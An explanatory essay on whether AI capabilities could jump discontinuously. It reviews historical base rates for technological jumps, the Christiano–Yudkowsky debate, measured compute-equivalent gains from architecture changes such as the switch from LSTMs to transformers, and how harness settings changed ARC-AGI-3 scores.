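AI Impacts treats its figure of 32 percent as a loose upper bound on the chance that an ordinary technology will jump, because it deliberately chose technologies that looked likely to have jumped. Large, clear jumps were rare even in these trends, making up 1.4 percent of new data points and 14 percent of total progress on average.

In 2020, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps, 24 percent of the sample, big. He then assumed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 of the 50, or 8 percent.

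Sempere's lower figure depends on that assumption and on one person's judgement of the cases. He suspects that his own interest in jumps led him to see too many of them. A commenter involved in the AI Impacts investigation compared the two projects and found large, clear jumps in three of the eight technologies that both covered. But some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, are broad, and a broad category could easily contain a jump even if most of the technologies within it never had one.

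Sempere also estimated how often jumps happen. He counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology, whichever was later, and left out printing. The average wait before a big jump was 88 years, or roughly a 1 percent chance a year for a technology that jumps at all. For AI, he raised his estimates to a 30 percent chance of ever having a large, clear jump and, if it does, a 2 percent chance each year. Together, these imply a 5 to 6 percent chance over ten years. He says he did not make this adjustment in a principled way, so the result is more one forecaster's opinion than a measurement.

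### Christiano's argument from competition

Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* argues that jumps should be rare because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. The worse version might cost more, run more slowly or fail more often. If many people are trying to build the thing and the worse version is almost as useful, someone will probably build that version first. Christiano accepts nuclear weapons as an exception, but thinks they had unusual causes, such as the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

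Penicillin fits his account. Grace found no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths or cases, although many people remember the drug as a sudden breakthrough. Doctors already had a drug that was much more unpleasant but seems to have worked about as well for patients who took it.

AI Impacts applies similar reasoning to software. A company that writes a better audio player can put it on many machines quickly, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Likewise, copying a human-level AI onto the world's computers would cause a jump only if the AI were already far better than the software it replaced.

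In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that inventions generally take a lot of work before they have large effects, and that larger rewards attract more people to do the work. The Wright brothers could get ahead because the first aeroplanes were worth so little that few others were trying to build one. Making aeroplanes good enough to matter took much more work, and by then there was an industry to do it. In fields as large as machine learning or semiconductors, he expects ideas that take little work and have big effects to be rare, because so many people have already looked for them.

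Some of Grace's data support him. She separated product features, which are desirable but not the product's main purpose, from other measures. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the 22 other trends averaged 0.7. One would expect this if people compete hardest on overall performance and leave larger gains untouched elsewhere. But she warns that the sample is biased toward trends that people had already noticed, and product features may be easier to notice and measure.

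### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky accepts that cruder versions of a technology often come first, but doubts that they have to matter. A slightly worse AI might exist for years without earning much money or changing how people live, and the important events might begin only with its successor. The worse version would then satisfy Christiano's rule without giving anyone much warning.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how this can happen. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but they could not affect the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When two British airmen made the crossing in 1919, they averaged around four times the speed of the fastest passenger liners. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Sixteen years of improvements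 therefore affected the record all at once. But anyone following the range and speed of aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming.

Yudkowsky also argues that progress need not be gradual just because it takes a lot of work. If a powerful AI costs $100 billion to build, progress is gradual only if several companies first invest $10 billion each and get much of the benefit. That assumes there is no large threshold between the two sums. He adds that some discoveries take 20 or 200 people, and that a core research team often works poorly with more than about 50. A large industry might therefore have little advantage over a small group with the right idea.

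Rob Bensinger, who took Yudkowsky's side, argued that even in a perfectly efficient market, people can be surprised by facts that nobody had discovered. The power of the first nuclear bomb depended on physics, and nobody could have predicted it from the history of ships and buildings. Rohin Shah, who was closer to Christiano, replied that if jumps are rare across many fields, there is probably a common reason, even if nobody knows what it is. He would start with a probability of about 5 percent for a jump in AI and raise it if AI had some feature comparable to the new physics behind the bomb.

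Bensinger's special feature was the human mind, which has already transformed the world once. Shah did not see why a brain should be a different kind of thing from a neural network. This is their main disagreement, and more examples of past technologies, such as bridges and telegraphs, won't resolve it. Someone who accepts the argument from human evolution has a reason to set the base rate aside that someone who rejects it lacks.

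Supporters of Yudkowsky's view also argue that a smooth trend may reveal little. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, accepts that a steady line on a graph often continues for another year or two, but argues that it is hard to know which height of the line corresponds to an important change in the world. A commenter on Sempere's post similarly asks who would have seen the continuity, since the Aztecs had no chance to follow European shipbuilding, however smoothly it may have progressed.

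### The exchange under *A Bear Case*

The same disagreement came up again in 2025, in a form closer to neural network design. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) predicted that none of the known ways of improving AI would be enough to reach AGI, though he expected existing methods to keep progressing. In the comments, he and several readers argued about whether small changes to language models could add up to a fundamentally different kind of system.

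Ruthenis doubted that inventors can get from one technology to another through many small changes, as evolution can with organisms and training can with a network's weights. He argued that nobody reached the aeroplane by adjusting carriages or the nuclear bomb by adjusting TNT. His example from AI was the transformer, which did not come from small adjustments to the earliest, simplest neural networks.

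Thomas Kwa, an AI researcher, answered that progress can be gradual without a continuous path between designs, as long as there are many separate sources of improvement and each is small once people have found the easy ones. His example was the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. When he wrote, contestants had cut the training time by a factor of 15 with 21 separate innovations. Each made training about 14% faster on average, and the gains compounded. The changes affected almost every part of the process, including the attention layers, the optimizer, the numerical precision and the software.

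A 15-fold reduction in training time does not imply a 15-fold compute-equivalent gain, because better software can finish the same number of operations sooner, and an improvement to a small model may not help a large one as much. Since the contest rewards changes that beat the current record, a new design that starts well behind the transformer would not appear among the 21, however good it might later become. The speedrun is therefore good evidence that many small improvements can add up to a large one, but it provides little evidence about designs that need years of development before they can compete.

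Ruthenis's reply concerned designs of that kind. Engineers developed the car by combining ideas from other fields, not by improving on the horse, and it eventually overtook the horse as the best way to travel. He expects AGI to arrive in the same way, from a line of research that is now out of favour. Its development would look continuous in hindsight but would surprise most people at the time.

Kwa agreed that new technologies often have different origins from the ones they replace, but denied that this makes performance jump. Cars in 1910 were only a little better than horses, and before good refrigerators there were poor ones that contaminated the ice with ammonia. Of Ruthenis's examples, Kwa counted only spacecraft as a jump, because of rockets. To lead to a takeover within a year in about 2033, a new AI design would have to bring as much progress in that year as the previous eight years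 combined. Kwa thought it more likely that a somewhat different design would appear in 2027, overtake the transformer in 2029 and then make progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

Ruthenis then said he had been arguing about whether designs change continuously, not whether performance does. He considered the effect on capability a separate question and preferred to reason about AI directly instead of comparing it with other technologies. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first seemed. If he is right about where AGI will come from, developers who only improve transformers may miss it. But capability would jump only if the new design started far ahead, and the history of cars and refrigerators gives little reason to expect that.

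### How far the record applies to AI

AI improves much faster than most of the technologies in these samples, which makes jumps measured in years hard to compare. The new superconductor roughly tripled the record temperature, which counted as 140 years of progress. The length of software tasks that AI agents can complete is estimated to double every seven months, so a tripling would take about 11 months and count as a jump of less than a year. AlexNet cut the error rate by more than a third but was only three to six years ahead. Ten-year jumps should therefore be rarer in AI than in slower technologies, but their rarity is little evidence about the chance of a two-year jump.

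High spending leaves less room for a sudden increase in resources. A commenter on Sempere's post recalled that such increases caused several of the jumps AI Impacts identified. Another commenter calculated the lead that a secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have gained by spending about $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate AI training was then growing, spending 10,000 times as much would have put the project slightly under four years ahead. Leading systems now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so the same $1 trillion would buy a smaller lead.

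The number of researchers matters most for ideas that are cheap to test and close to existing designs. If a small change to the transformer helped a small model immediately, many groups could find it, and competition gives each a reason to look. Christiano's argument is strong here, and probably justifies a lower chance of a jump than the general history of technology does. It is weaker for changes that help only in very large models, because few companies can afford to test them, and for unfashionable approaches, which can remain almost unexplored in a crowded field, as ceramic superconductors did until 1986.

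A new approach could also matter more for the speed of later progress than for its first result. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, and forecasters who moved the old trend line up to the new level without making it steeper would underestimate that progress.

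## How much past changes of model architecture gained

Past changes to language models show how much a new architecture can add, which a base rate from ships, bridges and explosives cannot. The largest was the transformer, which appeared in 2017 and soon replaced the LSTM. Researchers have since measured how much less computing power the transformer needs for the same result. The reduction grows with the size of the training run, so the switch looks like a modest improvement in small models and a very large one in big models.

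### How an LSTM and a transformer read a text

An LSTM reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its memory is a fixed-length list of numbers that it carries from one token to the next. At each new token, parts of the network called gates calculate how much of each number to erase, how much new information to write, and how much of the memory to pass on for predicting the next token. Everything the network needs from earlier in the text has to fit into this memory, so details from far back tend to fade. Each step also depends on the result of the previous one, so a computer cannot process all the tokens of a text at once, even during training.

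A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token. In each attention layer, it calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion. If the word "it" refers to a kettle mentioned 300 words earlier, the list for "it" can draw directly on the list for "kettle". A small network then processes each token's list separately, and the next layer repeats both steps. During training the whole text is available from the start, so a computer can process all its tokens in parallel. But doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens.

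### The compute-equivalent gain

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines a method's compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), because the gain can depend on the size of the training run. A new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old method's performance with compute C. If f(C) is 4, the new method needs a quarter of the compute.

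When both methods follow scaling laws with the same floor, the gain follows from the constants in those laws. Suppose the part of the error above the floor is a_old · C^(−α_old) for the old method and a_new · C^(−α_new) for the new one. The new method gets only C/f, and the two errors must be equal:

a_old · C^(−α_old) = a_new · (C/f)^(−α_new)

Dividing both sides by a_new and raising them to the power −1/α_new leaves C/f alone on the right. Solving for f gives

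f(C) = (a_old/a_new)^(1/α_new) · C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same factor at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute. Such a method can be worse than the old one in small runs, where f is below 1, and far better in large ones.

For the LSTM, Gundlach and colleagues measured an error above the floor of 39.7 · C^(−0.067), and for a modern transformer 86.2 · C^(−0.093). Putting these constants into the formula gives

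f(C) ≈ 0.00024 · C^0.28

The gain is about 7 over an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP and about 26 over one trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP. Every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles it.

### Many small changes and one large one

Gundlach and colleagues changed one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which are mostly the weights of its connections, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. A newer activation function, the rule each unit applies to its input, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding token order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Moving a normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, reduced it by a factor of 1.87. Among the training choices, the optimizer AdamW needed 1.67 times less compute than an older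 one, and learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5 percent.

Multiplying these separate gains overstates their combined effect. Their product, including the switch from the LSTM, is 21.7, but the LSTM needed only 7.9 times as much compute as the complete modern transformer. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts do not suit the old engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Adding up gains from separate papers risks the same mistake. The nanoGPT speedrun avoids it because every new entry has to beat a record that already includes the earlier changes.

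The team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same collection of web text to see how the gains vary with scale, tuning the learning rate for each architecture. They also trained a "retro" transformer with four components returned to an early form. Its scaling exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, so the four newer components together hardly changed the exponent. The LSTM's exponent was only 0.067. The modern transformer was 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM at a fairly high error and 29 times more efficient at a lower error. Changing the optimizer had little effect on the exponent.

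### Extending the curves to 2017 and 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the compute that developers of notable models used in later years. They estimate that the transformer was about 77 times more efficient than the LSTM at 2017 levels of compute. At the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they estimate that an early transformer design was about 352 times more efficient than the LSTM when compute was split between model size and data according to the standard advice before Chinchilla.

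The figure for 2017 is more than twice what the formula for f(C) gives, apparently because it starts from the transformer's compute. When a gain grows with scale, its size depends on which model's compute one holds fixed. On the fitted curves, a transformer needs about 26 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP. But an LSTM would need about 90 times more compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP, because LSTMs improve more slowly as compute increases.

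The extrapolation covers a factor of more than 10,000 in compute, so small errors in the exponents cause large errors in the estimate. The researchers tested this by making the difference between the exponents 25 percent smaller or larger while keeping the curve's value at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. Their estimate of the total gain from all innovations by 2023, originally 3,360, then ranged from 485 to 35,860.

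The LSTM's curve is less certain than the transformer's. The team used a plain single-layer LSTM and found very little published work on how to scale one up, whereas researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers. Better settings might give the LSTM a steeper curve and shrink the gap. However, the experiments used texts of only 128 tokens, and longer texts might have widened the gap. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found the transformer's scaling advantage came from making use of long contexts.

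Some sources cite larger figures from an earlier version of the paper. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives 91 for the transformer in 2017, and Epoch AI gives a total of over 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP. The totals differ partly because 10²³ FLOP is nearly eight times the compute at which the current version stops.

The compute-equivalent gain also measures only the number of operations, not how long they take. An LSTM with 77 times more compute might have taken impractically long to train, because it has to process each text in order. The measure therefore leaves out some of the transformer's value, which came from making very large training runs practical.

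### A jump of about three years and a steeper slope

The 77-fold gain equals about 3.1 years of growth in training compute, because the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year (log 77 ÷ log 4.1 ≈ 3.1). If a developer in 2017 had switched from the largest LSTM they could afford to a transformer trained with the same compute, the transformer would have been as good as an LSTM could become about three years later through growth in compute alone.

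Three years is probably too high an estimate for the jump, because LSTM methods would have kept improving. If they had become 1.5 times more efficient each year, catching up would have taken about 2.4 years. The gain was also much smaller in small experiments, worth less than a year and a half of growth in compute at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

If the extrapolation is roughly right, the switch to transformers brought both a jump and faster progress afterwards. With compute growing 4.1 times a year, the fitted exponents imply that an LSTM's error above the floor would fall by 9 percent a year and a transformer's by 12 percent, which is about 39 percent faster on a logarithmic scale. The jump was far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and the speed-up was somewhat smaller than the factor of 1.5 to 2 that Thomas Kwa expected from the transformer's successor.

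The size of the jump also depends on when people make the discovery. If nobody had tried a transformer until 2023, the switch would have brought a 352-fold gain, equal to just over four years of growth in compute. Forethought, a research organisation, notes more generally that a scale-dependent improvement has a larger effect if people find it later. This is the best reason in the record to expect a jump from an untried architecture.

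The same growth, however, makes the improvement easier to notice. Forethought argues that a badly built transformer would still obviously beat an LSTM in 2026, because even a poor version might be 100 times more efficient than the LSTM, where a good one is 1,000 times. A design whose advantage grows quickly with scale is therefore unlikely to stay hidden for long if researchers try it in large models. But they may not try it, because small tests are a poor guide to how a design performs at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A design that looks bad at small scale but good at large scale would fail the small tests that laboratories use to decide what to test in large models.

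Scale-dependence also weakens an argument for gradual progress. Transformers become about 63 percent more efficient every year relative to the LSTM as training runs grow, even if nobody changes their design, but the same series of models shows no yearly improvement relative to an ordinary transformer. A smooth trend in efficiency therefore does not prove that many small ideas produced it, because a single idea combined with steadily growing training budgets would produce the same trend. If budgets stopped growing, the trend would stop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute, after which capability stagnates until compute grows again.

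### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

Correcting the training recipe also gained more at larger scales. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on a bigger model. Given ten times the compute, their rule called for a model about 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, the Chinchilla paper concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to experimenting on small models and partly to leaving some parameters out of the count.

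To calculate the cost of the error, Gundlach and colleagues assume that Chinchilla's scaling law is correct. They work out the error of a model that follows Kaplan's rule, and then how little compute would reach the same error with the better split. The gain is

M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ · C · (28,737.9/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512

The term in brackets is the error above the floor under Kaplan's rule, and the rest of the formula converts it into the compute that the better split would need to reach the same error. M is close to 1 between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the two rules do almost equally well in that range. M rises to 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and to about 7 at 10²³ FLOP.

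The 3.7-fold gain equals a little less than a year of growth in compute. It is a good example of a small change with a large effect, because developers only had to alter a ratio. But it corrected a mistake that had begun to waste a lot of compute only as models grew, and the researchers caution that nobody knows which rule many developers were following. The switch from the LSTM makes up 72 percent of the total gain they reconstruct for 2012 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the correction brings the share to 88 percent.

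### Data and model recipes since 2019

The transformer has remained the standard architecture, so progress since 2019 gives some idea of how much developers gain without replacing it. In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that separates the gains from better models from the gains from better data. For each year, they chose one public text dataset and one openly published model recipe, which included the architecture and training choices such as the optimizer. They trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, then tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions, most of them multiple choice.

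At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, an average of 1.51 times a year. Switching from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one gave 3.7, an average of 1.24 times a year. Better data and better models helped almost independently of each other. Six years of published work on model recipes gave a smaller gain than one year of additional compute, at the rate training compute has grown.

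The experiment probably understates what the model changes achieved, because it was small. Several of the changes keep large training runs from breaking down, for instance by preventing sudden spikes in the size of the updates, but bring no measurable gain in a small run that would have been stable without them. Others help mainly with long texts, or make a finished model cheaper to use. The gain from data, by contrast, may shrink as models grow, because a large model has more capacity to learn from mediocre text. Forethought cites a paper which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data at all.

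The period also starts after the biggest change, the move to the transformer. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and that OpenAI language model was already a transformer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that refining an architecture brings modest gains in small models, but it is no evidence about how much replacing one can gain.

### Estimates of yearly progress

Most estimates of how fast AI methods improve come from comparing published models rather than from controlled experiments. Researchers record when each model came out, how much compute it used and how well it performed, then calculate how quickly the compute needed for a given result has fallen. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used this method and estimated that the compute needed fell by a factor of about three a year, or 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The method does not estimate the gains from individual innovations,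 and its total includes improvements in data as well as in algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a factor of 3,360 over the same period, or about 2.1 a year.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the results of 38 benchmarks on a single scale and estimated that better model design and training cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about six a year. The estimate depends on how much capability extra compute adds when design and training stay the same, and they had enough data to measure this for only three families of Meta's Llama models. One family implied a factor of 4 a year and another implied 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the range was from 1, which means no progress, to 50. The calculation also assumes that the gains are equal at every level of compute, which they acknowledge may not be true.

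Estimates of yearly efficiency gains collected by Epoch AI range from about 1.1 to 300 times. The Epoch AI writer's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. This guess covers all stages of training, including the gains from reasoning models. The writer also explains why such a number is hard to believe. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10 times a year it should be about a million times more efficient, but the two models' designs do not differ nearly enough to make that plausible. The writer suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better data and from a few changes whose gains grew with compute.

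Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a statistical problem with these estimates. The 2024 calculation assumes that all laboratories in a given year have equally good methods, but some are ahead, and a laboratory's methods may influence how much data and compute it chooses to use. If laboratories with better methods need less data, the calculation will underestimate the value of data and attribute too much improvement to the passage of time, which it counts as progress in methods.

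Whitfill's evidence is that controlled experiments put the exponent for data at around 0.37, whereas the 2024 calculation found 0.04. Since the estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, Whitfill's first guess is that the estimated rate is about nine times too high. That correction would reduce a threefold improvement per year to only about 13 percent per year.

The calculation could also underestimate progress, if the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year appeared as 16.5 percent or as 93 percent, depending on the direction of the link between methods and data. The writer at Epoch AI, who worked on the 2024 estimate, calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still expects severalfold progress each year, because different methods of estimation point to it.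 The yearly figure is too uncertain to show whether a particular change was a jump. An architecture that made models four times more efficient would be more than a year ahead of a trend of threefold progress a year, but only about seven months ahead of a tenfold trend.

### Newer architectures

Gundlach and colleagues cover innovations only through 2023, and architectures have kept changing since. Many recent models combine attention with layers that keep a running memory, as an LSTM does. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes such hybrids as mainstream and gives the example of Qwen3.5, which has three running-memory layers for every full-attention layer. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compared a similar hybrid with a pure transformer at sizes from 60 to 760 million parameters. The hybrid needed less data and compute, but the paper notes that changing the architecture generally has little effect on the exponents.

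Other gains are also modest. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes another new design as 1.74 times more efficient than OLMo-3, an openly published transformer. That gain is equivalent to less than five months of growth in compute. The figure comes from the design's developers, and no one else appears to have checked it.

Chen and colleagues provide the clearest recent evidence that an architectural change can alter the slope. They add layers to their model during training. At some point between halfway and four-fifths of the way through, they copy the middle layers and then train the copies separately. They also add a step between the blocks of layers that rescales the numbers and mixes the network's early representation of the text back in. The method changes both the architecture and the training procedure.

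The gain over a standard transformer rose from 1.30 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.55 at 10²⁰. The rescaling step alone, which hardly affects running time, gave a gain of 1.12 at the smaller scale and 1.25 at the larger. The team then trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times more compute than any run in the fit, and its error was slightly below the prediction. At that size the gain was 1.8, measured against the extrapolated curve for a standard transformer. The team projects a gain of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

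They also report that the model used about 20 times less compute to match a version of GPT-3. That comparison mixes the effect of the new design with six years of other improvements, including different training data, and they call it indicative rather than controlled.

Architecture may matter more when text is scarce. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models on the same 100 million tokens ten times over. Models that reused the same layers several times for each token needed 2.2 times less compute to match the best result of a carefully tuned standard transformer. When fresh text was plentiful, reusing layers was less efficient than giving each pass its own weights.

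The largest gain reported for a change since the transformer comes from mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks but use only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of 2. Forethought points to two papers that found larger gains which grow with compute. One estimated a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but either would make mixture-of-experts a second architectural change whose gain depends on scale.

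The table converts the gains into years of growth in training compute at 4.1 times a year.

| Change | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain | Years of compute growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 2017 levels, extrapolated | 77 | 3.1 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| LSTM to transformer | 1.3 × 10²², extrapolated | 352 | 4.2 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 1.3 × 10²², calculated | 3.7 | 0.9 | Gundlach and colleagues |
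| Mixture-of-experts, lower estimate | 10²² | 7 | 1.4 | Forethought |
| Mixture-of-experts, higher estimate | 10²⁰ | 20 | 2.1 | Forethought |
| Adding layers during training | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1.8 | 0.4 | Chen and colleagues |
| Adding layers during training | 10²⁵, projected | 2.7 | 0.7 | Chen and colleagues |

None of the newer changes comes close to the transformer's gain over the LSTM. But new architectures are now compared with a transformer that thousands of people have spent years tuning, and they are often trained with the transformer's settings. Chen and colleagues found that their rescaling step lost its entire advantage in slope when they used settings chosen for a standard transformer. A laboratory that didn't tune the settings separately would have concluded that the change did not improve scaling, and would have had no reason to try it in a larger model.

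## Large gains from changes in how a model is run

Large gains can also come from changes to the harness, the software that runs the model. In two separate tests in 2026, letting a model keep more of its earlier thinking raised its score on a set of puzzle games by tens of percentage points. Much of what two widely publicized small networks achieved also came from feeding them their own earlier output, which is the basis of today's reasoning models.

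### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, runs ARC-AGI, a series of tests that measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The designers try to keep prior knowledge from helping. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of games.

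*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, describes a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, players can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. They have to find out what the keys do and how to win by trying, and later levels combine what they learned in earlier ones. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The public games are deliberately easier.

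An AI system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system completes the level in a actions, it scores

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. An unfinished level scores zero. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that completes only the first three, at the human baseline, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 percent. If it needs twice as many actions on each, it scores 10 percent. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Reasoning and other internal operations don't count as actions.

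Because the formula squares efficiency, a harness that halved the number of actions a model takes could quadruple its score without helping it complete any more levels. A large rise in the score can therefore reflect a smaller improvement in play.

The foundation's claim that humans can solve all of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed a level. OpenAI estimates from the records of human play that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

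### What the harness threw away

OpenAI was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, although it had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

First, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. Second, once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness discarded the oldest part. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 grids, while the human baseline for one level of a public game is about 50 actions.

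OpenAI's own harness changed both features. It kept the private reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarizes old material when the record gets too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. It spent less time on each move because it no longer had to reinterpret the game from scratch.

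OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Its harness also set the length limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. OpenAI says this hardly matters because most of the text is grids, which take about one token per character. More importantly, OpenAI tested its own model on public games, so the experiment could not show whether the gain would carry over to games that developers had never seen.

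Even the wording of the instructions affected what models remembered. The original instructions mentioned that the model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn. Most models used their replies to write notes, but the GPT and Gemini models returned only an action, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation then rewrote the instructions to invite notes explicitly. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000.

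In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responds that general-purpose settings are acceptable if developers did not design them for the benchmark and every customer can use them. He objects only to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He acknowledges that letting each company use its own settings could make comparisons less fair, but accepts this if the companies report their settings and costs clearly.

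The claim in the article's headline is also doubtful because it compares OpenAI's 38.3 percent on the public games with 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the harder semi-private ones. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the semi-private ones, so the choice of games alone makes a considerable difference.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

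In September 2026 the foundation ran its own comparison on the semi-private games, using OpenAI's newer model GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning and compact long conversations. The foundation repeated the test at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

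| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gain in points | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
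| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7 percent with the Standard harness to 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, but at different effort settings. At the same setting, the gain ranges from about 36 points at max effort to about 80 at low. Changing the effort setting moved Astra's score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter. Astra scored far higher at low effort with the Provider Adapter than at max effort with the Standard harness, and the run cost less.

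Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps a model that doesn't reason privately writes more of its thinking in its reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort its thinking is private and gets lost. The Provider Adapter also raised the score by more than 60 points at the "none" setting. If that setting really turns off private reasoning, the adapter had little private reasoning to preserve, and most of the gain must have come from how it handled old context.

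The Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster overall. When Astra solved a game with both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. At maximum effort with that harness, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels.

### A new ability or a suppressed one

The Provider Adapter did not change Astra's weights, and its runs cost less, so the extra points did not come from more training or more spending per game. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and runs them that way in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The Standard harness removed this reasoning, which the model had learned to rely on, so the Provider Adapter is better described as restoring an ability than as creating one.

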